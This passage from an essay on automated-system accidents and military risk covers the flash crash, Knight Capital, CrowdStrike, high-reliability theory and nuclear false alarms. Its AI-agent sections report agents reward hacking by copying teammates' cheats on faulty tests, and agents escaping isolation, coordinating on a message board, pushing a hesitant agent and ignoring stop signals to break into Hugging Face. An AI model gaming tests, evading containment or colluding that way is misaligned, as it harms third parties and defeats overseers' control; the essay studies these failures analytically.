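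The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it took 20 minutes, according to the regulators' summary quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010).

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much at once, were among the first buyers. They had built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. High volume often means that buyers are plentiful, but much of this volume was traders passing contracts among themselves. The E-Mini's price fell by about 3 per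 cent.

As a rough calculation, suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands k times within a minute. That adds k contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09k more in the next minute. Once k reaches about 11, each sale leads to at least one more and the loop sustains itself. This is the threshold R = 1 in the earlier propagation model. Neither the fund nor the high-frequency traders could have found this threshold by testing only their own program, because it depends on both sides' programs.

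The worst moments came at 2:45, when the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, nearly half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent, and orders to buy fell to $58 million, about 1 per cent of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, described a final drop of 12.75 points in about half a second.

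At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

The regulators credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. A single crash can't prove this, because prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. But the market recovered while the program that set off the fall was still running, so it is possible to interrupt a cascade like this one without first finding its cause.

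Other safeguards made things worse. When share prices swung sharply, many firms' trading systems shut themselves down, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew that certain shares had almost no serious buyers or sellers left. Some traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchange's pause had stopped every E-Mini trader at once, whereas the private shutdowns removed some participants and left the rest trading with fewer buyers and sellers. An air-defence battery that shuts itself down when its data look wrong could similarly leave a gap that its neighbours would have to cover.

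Investigators have disputed the causes since. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", pointing to the large sale, the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers. *The Flash Crash*, a study that used the exchange's own records of E-Mini trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days, trading heavily while holding small positions. Scharre, reviewing the research up to 2016, concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

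If the high-frequency programs behaved normally, the crash resembles Perrow's system accident more closely than most military mishaps do, because the programs' ordinary behaviour became dangerous in combination with a seller that ignored price. But in April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market that day. The CFTC's head of enforcement said that his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Manipulation and accident may both have played a part. The authorities had complete trading records and were not under attack, yet they took almost five years to bring the charge. A military staff would have to judge within minutes whether an enemy had caused a malfunction.

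### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash required several firms' programs to interact. On 1 August 2012, one faulty system at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, caused a comparable runaway. According to *SEC Charges Hedge Fund With Violations of Market Access Rule*, the router that sent Knight's orders to the market still contained a function the firm no longer meant to use. In late July, Knight made a mistake while installing new code in the same router. Certain customer orders then triggered the old function, which could not recognise when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

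When the market opened, Knight Capital's router began processing 212 small customer orders. Over the next 45 minutes, it bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154 companies, in over four million transactions, according to the SEC's order against the firm. Knight lost more than $460 million.

A simple buffer could have stopped this almost at once. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists the controls that the SEC found missing, including one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router without any information about the old function, because 212 orders went in and millions came out. Knight did have a tool for monitoring financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool could not halt orders automatically when the firm passed its limits. The router went on trading while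 the technical staff looked for the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also produced messages that could have led staff to the problem, but nobody had designed them as alarms.

Perrow would probably not count Knight's failure as a normal accident, since the firm made large and avoidable mistakes. The SEC (2013) also faulted its safeguards and fined it $12 million. The case is better evidence about coupling, because Knight's staff had to understand the fault before they could halt it, whereas the exchange's safeguard in 2010 paused trading without anyone first having to find the cause.

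### When several checks fail together

Adding checks is the usual way to catch faulty decisions, but the benefit depends on whether the checks fail for separate reasons. Suppose two checks examine every proposed target, and each misses one error in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss one error in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each check's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, such as an outdated map that both rely on. The probability that both fail is

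0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000. The small shared portion makes a double failure roughly fifty times as likely. It also removes almost all the value of a third check, if the same cause defeats that one too.

| Number of checks | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 |
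| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

Improving each check helps less when both can fail from the same cause. If engineers make each of the two checks fail a tenth as often, independent checks will fail together a hundredth as often, but checks with a shared cause of failure will still fail together about a tenth as often. Once the shared cause accounts for most joint failures, giving one check a different map improves safety more than adding another check that uses the same map.

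Scharre's example of a common-mode failure is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. An earthquake cut off grid power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which flooded 12 of the generators. If each generator had failed independently one time in 100, the probability of losing exactly 12 would have been about 1 in 10²³. But so many stood on low ground that a single flood could disable nearly all of them.

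Weapons that run copies of one AI model raise the same problem across a whole fleet. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, each might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misidentifying its target on a given day. If the drones fail independently, the fleet will average about one failure a day, with more than five on only about six days in 10,000. If they all fail on the same input and all meet it together, the average is still one failure a day, but 999 days in 1,000 will typically have no failures and one will have 1,000. A test programme that reported only the average would not distinguish these two fleets.

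Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Drones in different places receive different sensor data, so a flaw in their shared software may not affect them all at once. But an enemy has an incentive to create conditions that trigger the flaw across the fleet, and can choose when to do so. Using several models would reduce the danger, but it would require more training and maintenance and create more combinations to test. The benefit would also be smaller if the models' developers trained them on much the same data.

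### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A common-mode failure on 19 July 2024 crashed more than eight million computers without any attacker. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs on customers' machines, sent an update to the Windows version at 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as a routine release to gather data on possible new threats. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. The new file caused the software to read outside its permitted memory, which crashed Windows.

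CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes in which machines had crashed at an average of about 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing it prevented new crashes but did not restore the computers that had already failed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 29 July, ten days later. The 78 minutes therefore understate how long the victims were without their machines.

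CrowdStrike's later changes indicate which buffers it had lacked. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists more automated tests, extra acceptance checks and additional layers of deployment, which release an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited, perhaps 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

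Staged release is an old and easy precaution, but cyber defenders have a reason to skip it. An attacker can exploit any machine that lacks the latest protection, so defenders want to update every machine quickly. If they skip the stages, a mistake in the update reaches every machine too. A military that sends new threat data to every drone or air-defence battery overnight would face the same choice, and the pressure to skip the stages would be greatest in wartime.

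### Cheating among AI agents

Copies of an AI model can also pass errors to one another when they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the bad test. The instructions forbade writing code specially to satisfy the test, and Vaid counted that as cheating.

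Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. A single accepted cheat in that file usually changed what the other agents did.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
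| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Vaid offers two explanations. The label may have served as permission, and the agents' written reasoning often cited the label. The file also supplied a working method, which would explain why many agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

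The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognise a fault in another agent's work that it would commit in its own, so two copies of a model do not always fail together. However, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a reviewed cheat went on to cheat themselves. The review was poor at stopping cheating from spreading because the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it.

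Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One agent in each network was planted to cheat, and 64 were planted to submit only honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent of agents cheated after the same three rounds.

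On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far an error spreads evidently depends on the task as well as on the agents and their connections, so a military could not measure it in one setting and rely on the result in others.

In a team experiment by Vaid, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when the system had already accepted the cheat. A warning may therefore have little effect if it arrives after an automated approval. Target-selection software that shows agents a list of previously approved targets could have the same weakness, though Vaid tested only programming.

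The results also depend heavily on the model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Buying the model that resisted best may not solve the problem, because Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

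### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began cheating without any planted example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

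Many of these agents had the same problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible. One stuck agent could do little with a fault like that, but hundreds of stuck agents that could communicate could divide the work among themselves.

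METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. They already had many of the required answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores. An AI system that misunderstands another machine can evidently end up carrying out a real attack on a third party, which is close to the kind of interaction Scharre worried about.

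The agents' hesitation was a weak buffer. They often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the board quickly took part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a message that set a six-minute deadline and told the first to go ahead. The agents also developed their own signals for "hold" and "stop", but some agents ignored these signals.

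An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the board's significance, and the tests resumed after repairs. The Hugging Face break-in followed on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting.

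As at Three Mile Island, people in different parts of the organisation each knew some of the explanation before the accident. Perrow's defence that warnings stand out only afterwards is weaker here, because agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated were visibly communicating, and this alone was a reason to stop. High-reliability theorists would see a failure to act on weak signals, and organisations can learn to act on them better.

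METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, within dates the company set, and used AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to read the enormous record. OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the account of the missed warnings is based largely on the company's own statements.

### How closely these cases resemble war

Markets, like armed conflict, involve secrecy, rivalry and speed, but an exchange can halt every participant at once. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator also cancelled trades from more than 20,000 orders, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Scharre notes that war has no arbiter to call "time out", so each side must build its own safeguards and cannot rely on the enemy to pause too.

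Falling prices also eventually attract buyers, which slows the fall. A strike may instead provoke a larger one, so comparing conflict to the flash crash probably makes conflict look more self-correcting than it is.

However, the crash exaggerates the danger for most warfare because it unfolded faster. Ships, aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, which gives people time to think. Cyber operations are the closest match to high-frequency trading, because attack and defence programs can interact thousands of times before a person has read the first alert.

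Market regulators also get far more practice than armies do. Scharre reports that a handful of automatic halts occur on an ordinary trading day, and that more than 1,000 occurred on one day in August 2015. Regulators adjust the rules as they learn from these small failures. Opposing armies' automated systems seldom meet before a war, so their first serious interaction may also be the first that anyone can study.

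The experiments with AI agents resemble interactions within one side's forces more than a clash between enemies. Vaid's agents worked in teams, and OpenAI's agents mostly cooperated and answered to a single company that could shut them all down. A military that lets its agents share files and build on each other's results would recreate many of those conditions. Enemy agents would presumably have little access to the shared record unless they broke into it.

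CrowdStrike's failure needed no opponent, so much the same failure could disable every computer in a military force that runs one security product on all of them. An enemy who noticed would then have days to attack, because the computers would stay down long after the supplier had withdrawn the update.

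## How high-reliability organisations contain errors

CrowdStrike and Knight Capital lacked safeguards that required no new technology. High-reliability theorists study organisations whose staff maintain such precautions every day.

### The Berkeley studies

High-reliability theory began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, shortly after Perrow published *Normal Accidents*. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that they were puzzled by organisations that were doing far better than expected, even though the research they had read, including Perrow's, implied that these organisations were bound to fail sooner or later.

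The group chose three organisations that its members already believed to be highly reliable: the federal air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

Three senior researchers followed the carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time and typing up notes every few hours. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and the third was in the tower learning how to launch and recover aircraft. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires had little value because they depend on researchers already knowing the basics of what is going on.

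Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported their observations of the carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the challenge to existing theory in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). In 1999 Karl Weick, an early member of the group, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld to condense the findings into five practices.

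None of them defined reliability by a maximum accident rate. Rochlin later listed six criteria, which Roberts reproduces, and most of them describe the demands on an organisation. To keep operating, it must be both safe and productive, and its managers can't easily trade one for the other. Staff can't learn the main task by trial and error, because they may not get another chance after the first error. They have to manage the technology in real time and respond to events that they can foresee only roughly. If safety or service slips, people notice and criticise it almost immediately.

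Rochlin came to regret the label "high reliability" because it implied an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The second label more accurately reflects what the group knew, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an organisation that has a disaster may still have been seeking reliability.

### Checks on the flight deck

A carrier's flight deck looks like a place where Perrow would expect trouble. It is so crowded that one of the researchers, moving pieces on a model of the deck, jammed it and could have freed it only by pushing an aircraft overboard. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart and tend to stay in their jobs, but a carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably nobody in the Navy was familiar with every task involved in running a carrier. This hampered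 an attempt to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson, because somebody would have had to enter almost everything there was to know about running the ship.

The arresting gear is the researchers' best-documented example of checking. A landing aircraft catches a cable with its tailhook, and machinery below deck stops it. The crew must set each of four arresting engines for the incoming aircraft's weight. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can tear the tailhook out, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck.

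Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, and the settings are repeated at two other stations. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners notice departures from the usual routine more than they follow the conversation. Because the teams work apart, all four engines are likely to be wrong together only if the tower gives the wrong setting, so the Navy placed further independent checks there. This is a good defence against common-mode failure because the crew know which cause of error the checks still share and guard against it separately.

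By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million engine settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting. Veterans estimated that the whole American fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated about one serious error per million settings.

The Enterprise's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ship may have been typical of a fleet that was very good at this task. If an average of one setting in a million led to a serious error, any ship would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million settings without one.

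Nobody knows how much the checks contributed, because crews did not record the errors that somebody corrected in time. If the teams made a serious mistake once in 1,000 settings, the checks must have caught 999 of every 1,000 mistakes to reach the estimated rate. If they made one only once in 100,000 settings, catching nine out of ten would have been enough.

### Stopping, reporting and training

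Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior when something looks dangerous. Officers may review and even criticise the decision, but they do not penalise a sailor for a mistaken call, and they often praise correct ones publicly.

The Navy also rewards people who report their own mistakes. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report led to all the aircraft being grounded. Rewards like this matter because the person who made a mistake may be the only one who knows about it.

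The 1999 paper also drew on a study by Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open. A rising number of reports can therefore be a good sign, and a very low number may mean that people are not reporting errors.

Constant training preserves these habits as the crew changes. At any time, almost everyone on board is both learning a job and teaching one. Chief petty officers, who have long experience in one specialty, move between similar ships and take their knowledge with them. Rochlin and colleagues count the high turnover as an advantage. New officers question established methods and experienced chiefs defend them, so people re-examine details that a settled crew might take for granted.

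### Authority that moves with the work

The carrier crews combined central control with local discretion by changing who decided as the work changed. Perrow could not see how one organisation could have both. According to Roberts, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine operations, but when the tempo rises or an emergency begins, the people with the relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank. Senior officers watch and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong.

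One senior officer compared these arrangements to overlays on the formal structure. Many officers changed roles several times in a day. Officers from many units planned the next day's flying differently, by arguing with one another in person and by phone, and they appealed to higher authority only when they reached an impasse, which was rare. Rank still mattered because it gave everybody a stable and familiar order to return to.

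The right to stop flights is a more direct answer to Perrow, because it gives junior sailors discretion over a single act. A sailor can halt the flying but can't rearrange the landing sequence, and the rest of the crew stay under central control and respond as they have practised. Like the exchange's automatic pause in 2010, a halt can come before anyone has diagnosed the problem. It is also usually safe, because aircraft already in the air can circle, refuel or land elsewhere.

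Moving authority to an expert is harder when nobody knows what kind of problem it is. The operators at Three Mile Island believed they had too much water in the reactor, so they had no reason to look for an expert on water loss. But Perrow's own account gives the high-reliability theorists some support, since he credits the discovery of the stuck valve to somebody who had just entered the control room. Rochlin and colleagues found several people in a carrier's combat centre who were "just watching" and following one another's jobs. At Three Mile Island, an observer who had not spent two hours adjusting the pumps might have questioned the operators' explanation sooner.

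### The five practices

The 1999 paper shifted attention from the structure of these organisations to what their people notice and how they respond. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) explain in *Managing the Unexpected* that the first three practices help people anticipate trouble and the last two help them contain it.

The book illustrates all five with a failure, the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. On 4 May 2000, firefighters lit a controlled burn meant to cover 300 acres. It escaped the next day, and two days later high winds drove it towards the town of Los Alamos. The fire burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

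| Practice | Meaning | What went wrong at Cerro Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treating any lapse or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system | Four controlled fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, but the burn went ahead |
| Reluctance to simplify | Looking for details that make a case different from familiar ones | The man in charge used a scoring scale wrongly posted online, which made the burn look easier than it was |
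| Sensitivity to operations | Paying close attention to front-line work as it happens | Officials argued over who would pay for a fresh crew while the fire grew |
| Commitment to resilience | Keeping the skills and resources to recover from errors that get through | The remaining firefighters had worked for close to thirty hours when relief arrived |
| Deference to expertise | Letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | At 3 a.m. a dispatcher would not send a fresh crew without asking a supervisor, who came in at seven |

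The 1999 paper used a more technical name for the fifth practice, "underspecification of structures", which means leaving it partly open who will make a decision. The practices are meant to keep errors from disabling the organisation, and Weick does not expect them to eliminate errors.

The Cerro Grande analysis identifies mistakes after the outcome is known, a weakness Perrow saw in most accident inquiries. Weick suggests that people deferred too little to expertise before the fire escaped, and that they may then have deferred too much to Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter who took charge. Others may have stopped watching closely because they trusted him to see any danger. Both judgements could be right, but the next crew would learn little from them about how much to defer. The book's first chapter also does not compare Cerro Grande with burns that had similar lapses and ended safely.

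According to The Field Guide's summary, the 1999 paper makes the bolder claim that the five practices loosen tight coupling. The flight deck partly supports this, since a sailor can stop the landings even though the process seemed unable to wait. But people can loosen a process only where they can interrupt it, and being more alert will not give a crew more time before an incoming missile arrives.

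### What the successes depended on

Reliability on the carriers required spare people and time. The Navy ran some units below capacity so they could take over the work of a unit that failed, and it trained many officers and senior sailors in several jobs. It also gave each ship a long period of practice, called a workup, before deployment.

The Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's workup to save money, and the researchers observed the effects. The crew had to finish their training during a demanding exercise at sea. They managed it, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher and morale suffered. This is the closest the carrier study comes to an experiment, because the Navy's methods and culture stayed the same while the preparation shrank. However, it involved only one ship, and the researchers gave their impression of the risk without counting accidents.

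It also helped that technology changed slowly. Carrier crews wrote radar data on boards with grease pencils and set the arresting gear by hand, and they changed their methods only after a unit had demonstrated an improvement at sea. Air traffic control rarely changed its equipment.

Carrier flying was far more dangerous in the 1950s, when the technology was changing quickly and the Navy was adopting jets and angled flight decks. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 American naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954, compared with seven in 2015. Better aircraft and changes in the amount of flying probably explain some of the fall, so it does not measure the effect of good organisation. However, it suggests that the crews the Berkeley group admired had inherited lessons from decades of accidents.

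Carrier crews also learned by doing the hazardous task itself, and they did it often. On a busy day, a crew might set the arresting engines between 600 and 1,000 times. Rochlin (1989), in *The case for experiential knowledge*, contrasts this experience with that of nuclear plant operators, who have rarely dealt with a serious event outside a simulator. The operators therefore have little basis for trusting their own judgement in an emergency that the rules don't cover. Crews who watch for a nuclear attack face the same difficulty, since they practise on simulations and false alarms.

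Finally, leaders had to protect safety from competing goals. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the theory, quotes a summary by the political scientist Scott Sagan that lists leaders' priority on safety first. It notes that Weick and Sutcliffe's five practices do not highlight this priority, redundancy or safety training. A manager could therefore adopt all five practices as habits of mind and still lack the money and authority that made them work on a carrier.

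Rochlin and colleagues describe a "can-do" culture in the Navy, in which officers are reluctant to admit they are not ready until matters are "far into the red zone". They add that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime, when units must accept some risks to get where they are needed.

Bourrier notes that society must also demand operation without failure, a condition that later writers tend to forget. Hospitals have borrowed the theory enthusiastically, and AHRQ, the American government's agency for health-care research, lists the same five practices for them. Bourrier nevertheless doubts that the health system will ever be a high-reliability organisation. A secret weapons programme has a different problem, because the public can't criticise lapses it never hears about.

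### Selection, closeness and peacetime

The Berkeley group chose its sites for their success, so it could not show that their practices made them reliable. Unreliable organisations might also train constantly and use overlapping checks. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects cases this way.

Roberts also tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an American gun crew just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain this until a veteran of the previous war recognised it as the stance for holding the horses, which were no longer there. Some practices of reliable organisations may be equally useless, and researchers who visit only successful organisations will have trouble telling which.

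The group's reply, according to Bourrier's history, is that they never intended to test a large sample. Most existing research dealt with disasters, which are easier to explain in retrospect, and the group wanted to find out how people kept hazardous work going on ordinary days. The choice of sites was reasonable for that purpose. A single well-run carrier can show that such performance is possible, but not that other organisations can copy it or that it will last. Three years of observation can't settle Perrow's claim that serious accidents come sooner or later.

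In 1993, Sagan's study of nuclear weapons set the two theories against each other. La Porte replied that they were not in competition and that his group's work could be regarded as a follow-up to Perrow's. The theories are compatible if Perrow is describing a tendency and La Porte is describing the effort it takes to resist it, but they conflict if Perrow means that no effort will be enough.

Perrow also accused the researchers of "going native", meaning they had become too close to the people they studied. There were grounds for suspicion, since La Porte was a former military pilot and the 1987 article thanked the Navy as "our gracious host". But the article also reported the shortened workup and the reluctance to admit unreadiness, neither of which flattered the Navy. Perrow and Sagan worked from documents written after accidents, which have their own bias because the people who wrote them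 already knew what had gone wrong.

A more damaging limitation is that the group studied only parts of these organisations, and a ship that was highly reliable at landing aircraft could be less reliable at navigation. The Enterprise had a good landing record but had recently run aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought that an unusually demanding exercise might have been partly responsible. The navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and Roberts believed that it would benefit from letting junior sailors speak up as they did on the flight deck.

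The researchers also watched mostly peacetime operations. Nobody was jamming the crew's radios, sending them false data or trying to sink the ship. Rochlin and colleagues accept that a crew needs a different kind of redundancy to survive battle damage, though they think this redundancy often improves safety as well. They could also reply that peacetime flying was still dangerous, since crews worked close to the limits of their equipment with live weapons on deck.

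That reply addresses tempo but not deception, so the findings may not carry over fully to combat. They apply better to warning centres and to air-defence crews on ordinary patrol, which operate in peacetime nearly all the time and could do great harm by mistaking a harmless object for an attack.

### Which mechanisms need minutes

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much time they need once something has gone wrong. The times below are rough estimates based on how people used each mechanism on the carriers and at Cerro Grande.

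| Mechanism | What people prepare in advance | Time needed during the event |
|---|---|---|
| Separate equipment and teams | A layout in which one cause can't easily disable everything | None |
| Training and reporting of small errors | Years of practice and a habit of admitting mistakes | None |
| Spare capacity | Staff who know more than one job | Seconds to minutes, to hand over the work |
| Right to stop | Clear authority, drills and protection from punishment | Seconds |
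| Overlapping checks | Listeners who know what normal work sounds like | Seconds |
| Moving a decision to an expert | Knowledge of who understands what | Usually minutes |
| Negotiating or improvising a solution | Broad experience and trust between units | Minutes to hours |

Even the quick mechanisms need a few seconds for a person to speak and others to react. The slow ones suit events like the Cerro Grande fire, where ten hours passed between the first request for a fresh crew and the fire's escape. If there are only seconds to act, an organisation has to rely mainly on what its people have prepared.

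This kind of preparation also fades without practice. Rochlin reported that operators of several highly reliable systems worried about plans to install more advanced technology. They feared losing their spare capacity, the chance to learn from small errors, and the experience they would need when a complex automated system failed. Errors might then become rarer but more serious. Rochlin had no measurements showing that this had happened, but he warned that each serious error could lead managers to add more automation, leaving operators with even less practice.

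## Nuclear false alarms as a test of both theories

Crews who watch for a nuclear attack have never handled a real one, so exercises and false alarms are the only evidence of how well they perform. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, used such alarms to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched formerly classified archives for accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to a series of false warnings in 1979 and 1980.

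### Sagan's opposing predictions

In a passage that *High reliability organizations* quotes, Sagan acknowledges that high-reliability theorists have no naive faith in rational individuals, but think that well-run organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". He then sets out where the two theories disagree.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first and say so consistently | Safety competes with other goals, such as readiness to fight |
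| Redundancy | Independent channels make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Extra channels add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks |
| Decentralisation | The people nearest a danger can respond quickly and well | Complexity calls for local discretion and tight coupling for central control |
| Learning | Staff learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Blame, faulty reporting and secrecy get in the way of learning |

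Nuclear weapons gave Perrow's theory a hard test because their custodians worked in conditions where high-reliability theorists expect success. They had large budgets, a strong fear of accidents and the power to select, drill and isolate their staff. The record was also excellent, with no accidental nuclear explosion and no accidental war. Serious safety failures here would count for more against high-reliability theory than the same failures in a refinery short of money. Perrow himself had thought warning crews were probably good at screening false alarms.

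### How the Americans sorted warnings

The American system had four main command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had its post in Nebraska. The other two were the post in the Pentagon and its reserve in Maryland.

Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three posts. Officers at those posts could therefore compare NORAD's analysis of an attack with data that had not gone through its computers.

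Officers discussed doubtful signals in telephone conferences at three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference, senior commanders joined for a threat assessment conference, and the president would join a missile attack conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts the conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980.

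| Conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

All the routine conferences arose because a sensor had detected something physical or because staff had changed the sensors' set-up. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate, but nobody had kept records of it. Yet two of the four alarms that reached senior commanders came from NORAD's own computer system, while a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch caused the other two. Perrow was right that crews had plenty of practice with false alarms, but they had very little practice with computer errors that showed missiles no sensor had detected.

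### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, corrects the popular story that somebody loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

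In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a White House military aide, passed on the account Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that ruled out a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

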